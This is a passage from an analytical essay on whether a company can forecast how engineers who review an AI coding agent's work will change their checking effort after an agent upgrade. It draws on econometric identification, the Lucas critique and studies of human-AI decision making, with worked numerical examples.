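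| Model | Share caught, agent errs 40% | Share caught, agent errs 30% | Share caught, agent errs 20% | Outputs left wrong, agent errs 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 80% | 80% | 80% | 4% |
| Effort of 1.25*e*³/3 | 80% | 69% | 57% | 8.7% |
| Effort of *e*²/2 | 80% | 60% | 40% | 12% |

The old agent left 8% of outputs wrong. Replacing it with one that errs 20% of the time would cut that share to 4% according to the first model and raise it to 12% according to the last. Econometricians say the model is not *identified*, because even unlimited records from the old agent would not be enough to determine which answer is right.

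The company can distinguish the three models by giving the engineer a second agent that errs 30% of the time. She will catch 80%, 69% or 60% of its errors, depending on which model is right. To distinguish 69% from 60% reliably, the company would need about 200 errors, or 700 code changes, and it would have to know which errors she missed. If the trial ends before she has adapted, she will still be catching 80% even if one of the effort formulas is right, and the company will wrongly conclude that she checks out of habit.

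### Different motives, same choices

*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) studies people who choose from a list of options and care about both immediate and later consequences. To work out what they want, a researcher must first assume how much weight they give to the future, how the unobserved influences on their choices are distributed, and what one of the options is worth to them now and later. Different assumptions can fit the same data equally well but imply different preferences. John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone do not reveal how much people care about the future, as *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) recounts.

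Magnac and Thesmar also assume that people know how likely each outcome is. If an engineer is still learning how reliable her agent is, her beliefs about its reliability are another unknown.

Part of the problem is that there are more payoffs to find than the partner's choices can determine. If she can read, skim or approve each of ten types of code change, there are 30 payoffs but only 20 independent probabilities, because the three probabilities for each type add up to 100%.

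Suppose the partner either reads a change closely or approves it unread, and that she reads 73% of changes. Under the formula McFadden used for commuters, reading must then be worth one unit more to her than approving unread. If the agent errs 40% of the time, that difference could arise because reading takes 1 unit of effort and an incident would do her 5 units of harm, since 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 1. It could equally arise from 3 units of effort and 10 units of harm, since 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1. Her choices after an incident don't reveal how bad it was, because she suffers the harm whatever she does next.

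| What the company changes | Share read if effort is 1 and an incident costs 5 | Share read if effort is 3 and an incident costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 73% |
| Pays a bonus worth 1 unit for each change read | 88% | 88% |
| Halves the effort of reading | 82% | 92% |
| Halves the agent's error rate | 50% | 27% |

The company can therefore forecast the effect of the bonus without knowing which set of payoffs is right. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) work out which forecasts are identified in this sense. They assume that the weight on the future and the distribution of unobserved influences are known. They confirm that a forecast is identified if the change adds a known amount to a payoff, and show that the same is true if it removes an option. If the change is proportional to a payoff, the forecast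 is identified only under restrictive conditions. The forecast generally isn't identified if the change affects how likely the consequences are. A new agent has this effect, since it alters the chance that an unread change will cause an incident.

A researcher can often get around this by assuming a formula for the payoffs, but if the formula is wrong, the forecast may be wrong too. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show this with a model of American farmland that set some costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero. When they estimated these costs from land prices, they rejected that assumption. The original and corrected models agreed on how land use would respond to a lasting change in crop returns, but they forecast opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax would cause.

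The hours that engineers spend clearing up incidents could serve as outside evidence of a cost that choices don't reveal, as land prices did here. Without such evidence, the company can report the range of forecasts that fit its data, an approach that Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues develop in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. If the two sets of payoffs in the table were the only possibilities, and she caught every error in the changes she read, the new agent would leave between 10% and 14.6% of outputs wrong. The old one leaves 10.8% wrong, so the company still couldn't tell which agent is better.

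### Goals and mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the engineer either pursues her goals competently or follows a habit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, allow for any kind of mistake. They describe a person by a goal and a *planner*, the procedure that turns her goal into behaviour, including all her biases. Any goal is then compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. An engineer who catches 80% of errors may want to catch them all but get tired. Or she may want errors to reach customers but be consistently wrong about how to make that happen.

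Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to recover the person's goal. A bare habit is simpler to describe than a goal combined with realistic human biases. Reversing both the goal and the planner also gives an explanation in which the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it, and this is about as simple as the original. The argument about simplicity is only semi-formal, because a description's simplicity depends on the language it is written in. Observing the person in more situations need not help either, since whatever goal we assume, some planner will match her behaviour in all of them.

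This is less of a problem for forecasting than it may seem, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows everything the person would do, and ask whether that reveals her goals. A company that knew how the engineer would behave with every possible agent could calculate each adapted-partner score without knowing what she wants. It would need to know her goals to judge whether a new agent makes her better off, and her mistakes to predict what happens if training corrects them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers must make assumptions about what counts as a mistake, perhaps starting from cases where people agree that someone is being irrational.

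### When the model is wrong

An assumption about the mistakes a person makes can determine whether they should be involved at all. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, people who treat the AI's advice as independent of their own information double-count the evidence they share with it, such as a failed test both have seen.

The framework measures evidence by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let the person's own evidence have a precision of 1, the AI's a precision of *a*, and what everyone knows beforehand a precision of 1. Let *λ* be the share of the AI's information that she already has. If she counts the shared evidence twice, her average squared error is

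1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*², where *T* = 2 + *a*

The first term is what her error would be if the evidence really were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. With *λ* = ½, the errors are:

| Who decides | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| AI alone | 0.500 | 0.385 |
| Person with AI, counting shared evidence twice | 0.444 | 0.401 |
| Person with AI, allowing for shared evidence | 0.429 | 0.375 |

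If only accuracy matters, a person who allows for the overlap should always make the decision, but a person who counts it twice should hand over to the AI once *a* exceeds 1.41. A developer who wrongly assumed that the person who double-counts weighs the evidence perfectly would keep her in charge at *a* = 1.6 and get an error of 0.401 instead of 0.385. Teaching her to allow for the overlap would be better than handing over to the AI.

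The paper calls automation inevitable as AI improves, but that is true only if the AI can gather enough information. If the person already knew only a fifth of what the AI knows, the threshold for automation would be 3.1, and the AI might never have access to that much information. If she already knew more than half, a weak AI would make her decisions worse than if she had no AI.

Models of how people respond to an algorithm that judges them can also assume too much competence. The standard model assumes that everyone knows the rule and changes just enough to pass, if passing is worth the cost. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) compare this approach to the attempt after Lucas's critique to base economic forecasts on models of individual behaviour. They argue that the standard model is a poor guide to designing rules.

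Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose true score is at least 60, and people are willing to raise their scores by up to 10 points to get a loan. Under the standard model, the lender should set the cutoff at 70, because everyone with a true score of at least 60 will reach it and nobody else will. The model also predicts a cluster of scores at exactly 70 and none just below.

Real scores often look different. American credit scores in 2003 were spread smoothly around 620, a loan cutoff used by many lenders, but not all. Restaurant ratings on Yelp showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star. Scores in New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass marks, but this was because teachers, who knew the rule and controlled the marks, were raising students' marks so that they passed. The jumps disappeared after grading reforms.

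The recommended cutoff is also unstable if a few people don't adapt. The lender will notice good borrowers with scores in the 60s and lower the cutoff to 60. People with true scores in the 50s will then raise theirs to 60, and the lender will have to raise the cutoff again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no stable rule exists if any fraction of people, chosen at random, don't respond strategically. Qualified people also have to spend at least as much to be accepted under the standard model's rule as they would under the best rule according to any of a broad class of other models.

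In Jagadeesan and colleagues' alternative, *noisy response*, each person responds as well as she can to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Scores then vary smoothly, stable rules exist, and the best cutoff is lower than in the standard model. This seems more realistic, since people in the Kenyan experiment did not always respond in the direction that the disclosed rule rewarded. But Jagadeesan and colleagues demonstrate the model with simulations, so the evidence against the standard model is stronger than the evidence that noisy response can forecast what people will do under a new rule.

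### Why do people under-use AI advice?

Researchers disagree about which mistake people make when they give an AI's advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first version 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Judged against the combined opinion of five specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI's predictions were confident and less accurate when they were uncertain.

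The study describes how people combine evidence with the equation

log odds of the final judgement = *b* × AI's evidence + *d* × own evidence

where each piece of evidence is also measured in log odds. If the two are independent, *b* and *d* should both be 1. For the radiologists, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.87, so they gave the AI far too little weight. They also seemed to treat its predictions as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray. Under-weighting the AI can't explain by itself why its advice sometimes made them worse, but counting shared evidence twice can.

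Agarwal and colleagues fitted the same equation to their later fact-checking experiment and got 0.8 for *b* and 1.6 for *d*. Those participants gave the AI nearly the right weight but were much too confident in their own judgement. In a more flexible model, correcting this overconfidence raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight on the AI raised it by only 0.1.

The two studies also use different definitions. In the radiology study, people count as neglecting the AI if *b* is less than *d*, which is true of both groups. The fact-checking study compares the weight people put on each source with the correct weight. Even when judged by the same standard, the estimates differ, and the difference affects which remedy will work.

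Suppose the AI's evidence favours a diagnosis by 4 to 1, the person's own evidence is 2.5 to 1 against it, and the two are independent. With no other information, the correct probability is 62%.

| Correction | Final judgement, radiologists' weights | Final judgement, fact-checkers' weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 41% |
| Weight on the AI set to 1 | 64% | 48% |
| Weight on own evidence set to 1 | 36% | 55% |

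Without a correction, both groups reject the diagnosis with similar confidence, so it would be hard to tell them apart from a record of this case alone. Correcting the weight on the AI leads only the radiologist to the right decision, while correcting the weight on their own evidence leads only the fact-checker to it. The groups are easier to tell apart when the person's own evidence is neutral, because the same advice from the AI then leads to a judgement of 59% with the radiologists' weights and 75% with the fact-checkers'.

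In practice, nobody observes a person's own evidence directly. The radiology study estimated it by having some radiologists assess the same case with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart. The fact-checking study inferred it from answers people gave without seeing the AI's assessment. This inference required assuming that everyone combines evidence in the same way and that the measures of effort capture how the AI changes what people find out. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis.

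They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. The two experiments can't test this, because they used different tasks and AIs as well as different people. The radiologists also didn't openly distrust the AI. They had seen its accuracy figures and fifty examples of its output, and only 16% said afterwards that it was inaccurate. The study doesn't show whether the radiologists combined the evidence badly or misunderstood what the AI's predictions meant.

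One response is to stop combining judgements. The radiology study concludes that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote it, and the physician Eric Topol have since called for clearly separating the roles, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

Neither experiment tested ways of correcting the mistakes. A company could test some by giving different groups of engineers different information. It could show one group the agent's track record, which should help engineers who underrate the agent. It could show another group their own track records, which should help those who overrate themselves. For a third group, it could mark which of the agent's warnings rest on tests the engineer has already seen, which should help only engineers who have been counting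 that evidence twice.

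## Do the partner's parameters stay fixed?

Suppose the company has solved these problems and knows that each missed error causes the engineer 2 units of trouble and that catching a share *e* of the errors takes her *e*²/2 units of effort. It can then forecast how hard she will check a new agent's work if both facts still hold when she works with that agent. But a year of lighter checking might make her worse at finding errors, and she might hesitate to overrule an agent that her colleagues trust. Calling these quantities structural parameters doesn't guarantee that they will stay fixed, so the company has to test whether they do.

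Economists have tested similar claims since the 1970s. They disagree about how often fitted relations stop holding when policy changes and whether structural models are any more reliable.

### How often do fitted relations break down?

Keynesian economists, whose models Lucas had attacked, treated the critique as an empirical question rather than a general principle (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*). Early surveys of the evidence favoured them. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) examined every article citing Lucas's paper in a large index of social science journals and found virtually no empirical support for the critique. They also cited many studies that seemed to refute it, using tests of *super exogeneity*, which check whether a fitted relation stays the same while the process behind the policy variable changes. British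 demand for money was one relation that passed.

A relation can also pass because the test is weak. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, ran the super-exogeneity test on data from a simulated economy where the critique mattered, and found that the test couldn't detect this in small samples. Small samples are normal in macroeconomics, since a few decades of quarterly figures give only one or two hundred observations.

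Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, also used simulations but gave a different explanation. He started from estimates of how the Federal Reserve's behaviour had changed. One estimate was that it raised interest rates by 0.8 points for each extra point of inflation before 1980, and by 1.5 points after 1987. He simulated economies in which people looked ahead and learned of such a change immediately, then fitted equations that ignored expectations. With 30 years of data on each side of the change, a test with a 5% false alarm rate typically detected a shift in 6% of samples, and at most 16%.

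The coefficients themselves barely moved, so weak tests were only part of the explanation. People's behaviour depended on the policy rule, but too weakly to make the old equations useless. When Rudebusch made spending about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the test detected the shift in up to 45% of samples.

Rudebusch's simulations leave out some of the changes Lucas had in mind. He did not consider shifts in the equations' constant terms, where a rise in expected inflation shows up in the Phillips curve example. He also had to strengthen the pre-1980 rule, because his method couldn't handle a central bank that raises interest rates by less than the rise in inflation. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, simulated a switch from such a weak rule to a strong one. The switch made the economy less volatile, so the fitted equations had smaller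 random errors afterwards. The usual tests assume that these errors are equally large before and after, and they miss many real shifts when the errors aren't. After correcting for this, Lubik and Surico found that the critique mattered in both their simulated data and actual American data.

If a company sees no change in its reviewers' habits after an upgrade, the habits may have stayed the same or changed too little for the company to detect. In the earlier example, a two-point fall in the agent's error rate lowers the engineer's catch rate from 80% to 76%, which is enough to turn a forecast improvement into a deterioration. But to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop in the catch rate with a standard test, the company would need about 1,700 errors from before the upgrade and as many from after. Collecting them would take more than 4,000 code changes in each period.

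### Are structural models any steadier?

Lucas's remedy was to model the choices behind people's behaviour. *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) used American data from 1966 to 1997 to test whether this works. It compared forward-looking models, in which spending and prices depend on what people expect, with a backward-looking model that only extends past patterns. By Lucas's argument, the backward-looking model should have broken down when the Federal Reserve changed its methods or its chairman. Instead, it passed the tests at every such date tried, with p-values from 0.19 to 0.66. The simplest forward-looking model failed decisively, and a more flexible version failed less clearly. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely break date instead of specifying one, the backward-looking model failed too.

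The forward-looking models may have failed because they were poor models even before policy changed. The simplest one's inflation forecasts had a correlation of −0.75 with actual inflation even in the years used to estimate it, compared with 0.80 for the backward-looking model. As Estrella and Fuhrer note, a model based on people's goals can be wrong about the goals, the constraints people face, or how they form expectations. Any of these mistakes can look like a change in the parameters when policy changes. A developer can't assume that a model of a partner's goals and constraints will forecast better than a simple record of past habits, and should test both on earlier upgrades.

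Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, estimated a structural model of the American economy while letting some of its parameters vary over time. In the model, firms can change their prices only at random moments, and a parameter sets how often. The estimates of this parameter drifted with inflation, and firms seemed to change prices more often when inflation was high. This is probably because firms choose when to change their prices, a choice the model treats as a parameter. But the estimates are imprecise, and the model assumes that the typical size of the economy's random shocks stays constant, so some of the drift may be spurious.

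Someone modelling code review could make the same mistake by assuming that the engineer reads a fixed share of changes. If she got a better agent and decided to read less, her decision would look like drift in that share. Modelling how she decides how much to read would solve the problem.

Parameters can also appear to drift when nobody has changed. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez describe an imaginary economy of young and old households whose patience never changes. An economist who models them as a single household that lives forever will find that its patience varies with the age mix of the population. In 2013, Yongsung Chang, Sun-Bin Kim and Frank Schorfheide also fitted a single-household model to data from a simulated economy of many different households, and found that the model's estimated preferences and technology depended on fiscal policy. The resulting bias in the model's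 forecasts was much larger than its margin of error.

The same thing can happen to a company that models its engineers as one typical engineer. Suppose that catching a share *e* of errors takes *e*²/4 units of effort for half of the engineers, who find checking easy, and *e*² for the other half, who find it hard. Each engineer loses 2 units from a missed error, as before.

| | Agent errs 40% | Agent errs 20% |
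|---|---|---|
| Share caught by those who find checking easy | 100% | 80% |
| Share caught by those who find it hard | 40% | 20% |
| Average share caught | 70% | 50% |
| Outputs left wrong | 12% | 10% |

If the typical engineer's effort is *ce*²/2, the old agent's records imply that *c* is 1.14. The model then forecasts that engineers will catch 35% of the new agent's errors and leave 13% of outputs wrong, so the company keeps the old agent when it should switch. If it switched anyway and estimated *c* again, it would get 0.8, as if checking had become easier for everyone.

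Modelling the two groups separately would remove the apparent drift, but the company can't do this from the old agent's records alone. Engineers who already catch every error could find checking slightly easy or very easy, and the company can't tell which until those engineers work with a better agent.

### Experiments and structural models

Economists have also moved away from structural models for reasons that have little to do with Lucas. In *Theory and Measurement*, Biddle and Hamermesh classified applied microeconomics articles from five leading journals and found that from the 1960s to the early 1990s, researchers broadly agreed on using mathematical models of choice to generate and test hypotheses. From the late 1990s, some relied less on theory and more on experiments, or on events that resemble experiments.

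Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued in 2010 that better research designs had made empirical economics much more credible. Michael Keane argued the same year that experimental work depends on assumptions just as structural work does, and that structural economists state more of theirs openly. Heckman has tried to reconcile the two sides with Marschak's maxim.

Angrist and Pischke's argument is strong when the company re-tests two agents in a randomised experiment, because the comparison doesn't require anyone's parameters to have stayed the same. Keane's point matters when the company considers a third agent that no engineer has used. If the company extrapolates from the experiment, it assumes that engineers will respond to this agent much as they did to one of the others. If it uses a structural model, it assumes that their goals and costs will be the same. The company can at least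 test the second assumption with data from the experiment, by estimating the cost of checking separately for each group and comparing the results.

### Skill that fades

The effort that checking takes may change because people get out of practice. Evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system that detects such growths. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

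The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never used AI, so a change in patients or workload over the same months could have caused some of the fall. But the doctors worked without AI both times, so the two periods are comparable in that respect. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) caution in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that people who do worse when they lose a useful tool have not necessarily become less able. Like Google's post-period experiments, the colonoscopy study measures how people perform under the old conditions after getting used to the new ones, so it picks up changes in habits as well as skill. The doctors may have become worse at seeing growths or got used to waiting for the AI to point them out.

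People can also learn an agent's mistakes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss an experiment in which 86 medical students diagnosed cases with or without advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right on most cases but consistently wrong on one type. When the students later worked alone, those who had used the AI got 26% of that type wrong, compared with 1% for those who hadn't. On other types, the students who had used the AI made almost no errors, compared with about 2% for the rest. Both results could arise if the students had learned to draw the line between two diagnoses where the AI drew it. To predict this, a developer would need to know the AI's particular mistakes as well as its overall accuracy.

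An experiment with high-school mathematics classes provides weaker evidence of harm. Students who practised with an unrestricted AI assistant scored 14 percentage points higher during practice than students without AI, but 5 points lower on a later exam without it. When Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data to allow for the small number of classrooms (44), the 95% interval for the exam effect ran from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 1.5, so the lower exam score could be due to chance. Students who used an AI designed as a tutor scored 36 points higher during practice and almost the same on the exam as students without AI. The exam took place minutes after practice, so the experiment did not measure whether skills fade over months.

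If skill fades with disuse, a richer model can include this change. Let the engineer's skill be *s*, and suppose that catching a share *e* of errors takes *e*²/(2*s*) units of effort. She then catches a share 2*qs* of the errors of an agent with error rate *q*. Suppose also that her skill gradually moves towards 0.6 + 0.5*e*, because checking keeps her in practice. The figures are made up.

| | Skill | Share caught | Outputs left wrong |
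|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent (errs 40%) | 1 | 80% | 8% |
| New agent (errs 20%), before skill fades | 1 | 40% | 12% |
| New agent, after skill fades | 0.75 | 30% | 14% |
| Old agent brought back, at first | 0.75 | 60% | 16% |

If a company treats her skill as fixed, its estimate of her cost of checking will become outdated. In the richer model, the numbers 0.6 and 0.5 stay the same whichever agent she uses, so the company can still forecast her behaviour, but it has to know which agents she has used before and for how long. The function *h*(*a*) depends only on the current agent, so it is enough to describe her only once she has settled into using one agent.

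If the engineer catches only 30% of the new agent's errors, as in the last row of the table, either her skill has faded or the company had the wrong formula for effort all along. To find out which, the company could return a randomly chosen group of engineers to the old agent. If they immediately catch 80% of errors again, the formula was wrong. If they start at 60% and improve with practice, faded skill is more likely, although slow-changing habits would produce the same pattern. A short test with a large reward for every error found could help distinguish faded skill from habit, because engineers could drop a habit to earn the reward but couldn't regain a lost skill that quickly.

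### Advice that changes what people want

An agent may also change the partner's goals. Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess modelled this in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022). In most models, a recommendation affects a decision only by providing information. In theirs, it also becomes the default, and departing from it carries a separate penalty. For example, a judge may be reluctant to release a defendant whom an algorithm has labelled high-risk, because she would be blamed if he committed a crime. People may also feel a loss more keenly when they went against advice. McLaughlin and Spiess show that decision-makers then respond too strongly to recommendations, and that withholding some of them can be better.

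Suppose the engineer loses 4 units if she approves a faulty change and 1 unit if she rejects a good one. Without a recommendation, she should approve any change with less than a 20% chance of being faulty. Now suppose the agent recommends approval or rejection, and going against the recommendation adds 1 unit to her loss, whether or not she is right. If the agent recommends approval, she approves any change that she thinks has less than a 40% chance of being faulty after taking the recommendation into account. If it recommends rejection, she rejects every change.

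A richer model can include this too, provided that the penalty for disagreeing is the same for every agent. The company could estimate that penalty by giving engineers the same information about risk with and without a recommendation. But a more accurate agent may be harder to overrule, because an engineer who wrongly overrules it will have less of an excuse. If the penalty for disagreeing with the new agent is 2 units instead of 1, she will follow a recommendation to approve unless the change has at least a 60% chance of being faulty. The company could not have predicted this from estimates made with the old agent unless it also knew how the penalty depends on an agent's reputation.

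The company could model that relation too, but it would need data from several agents with different reputations. Each addition to the model introduces new quantities that must stay fixed, and the company has to estimate them from the few agents its engineers have used. If an engineer's goals, skills and beliefs all depend on the agent in ways that no earlier agent revealed, none of those estimates will apply to a new agent, and the company can only release it and observe what happens.

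Changing goals also make the result harder to judge. An earlier argument was that adaptation can't worsen a score that includes everything the partner cares about, if she judges the agent correctly. But an engineer who has come to dislike overruling the agent may be content with decisions she would have regretted a year earlier. Whether adaptation has hurt her depends on whether the company uses her old goals or her new ones, and it can't tell from her behaviour which to use.

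### When is a new agent a modest change?

A developer may not need a structural model for a small upgrade. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) studies when a central bank can safely rely on fitted relations. In its model, the bank occasionally switches between low and high growth in the money supply, and the public has to infer from the figures which policy is in force. A decision has a direct effect, with people's beliefs held fixed, and a further effect if it leads them to suspect a switch. These correspond to the direct effect and the adaptation effect of a new agent.

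Leeper and Zha call an intervention *modest* if its direct effect stays well within two standard deviations of what is normal under the current policy. People then have little reason to think the policy has changed. Many of the decisions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest in this sense, though still large enough to matter. Leeper and Zha also found that a small but lasting intervention is more likely to make the forecasts unreliable than a large but brief one.

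The reviewing engineer shows why. If the old agent errs 40% of the time, *n* changes contain 0.4*n* errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.24*n*). With a new agent that has a lower error rate *q*, the expected number of errors falls two standard deviations below normal after

0.96/(0.4 − *q*)² changes

The table assumes that she reviews 20 changes a week and finds out about every error.

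| New agent's error rate | Changes until its record looks unusual | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 2,400 | over two years |
| 30% | 96 | about five weeks |
| 20% | 24 | just over a week |

By this measure, the two-point upgrade remains modest for over two years. The fixed-partner forecast that 7.6% of outputs will be wrong may stay fairly accurate throughout, and the company may replace the agent before the figure reaches 9.1%. But an agent that errs half as often as the old one soon stops being a modest change.

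This calculation assumes that she learns about the agent only from its work. A company usually announces a new agent, and the engineer may check less from the first day if she hears that it makes half as many errors. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment responded this way to a stated accuracy. The measure also covers only her beliefs about the agent's reliability. If a new agent errs as often as its predecessor but takes over all the testing, the change would look small by this measure, even though she could lose her skill at testing.

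Small upgrades also add up. Ten upgrades of two points each would halve the error rate. A developer who adds up ten fixed-partner forecasts assumes that the engineer never notices the trend. Monetary policy forecasters face the same difficulty. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, note that the Sims and Zha method, which treats every interest-rate decision as a surprise, is reasonable only for modest changes over short periods. When they used it to choose a path for American interest rates from 2006, the path required large surprises in several consecutive quarters, which they acknowledge makes the assumption less credible.

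Frequent upgrades also raise an older objection that Christopher Sims and others made to Lucas's examples. The examples treat a policy change as a single event that nobody expected and that will never recur. Leeper and Zha explain that this is inconsistent, because the government does something people had thought impossible. In 1982, Thomas Cooley and colleagues proposed that people instead assign probabilities to all the rules a government might follow, and never rule out a return to an old one.

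This describes many users of AI agents better than a single switch does, because they have seen several versions and expect more to come. If an engineer has started skimming the agent's work after fifty clean changes in each of the last dozen releases, the company can use that rule to forecast her response to the next release without knowing how much effort checking takes her. The rule would be much less reliable for an agent unlike any of those twelve, such as one that puts its changes live without waiting for her approval.
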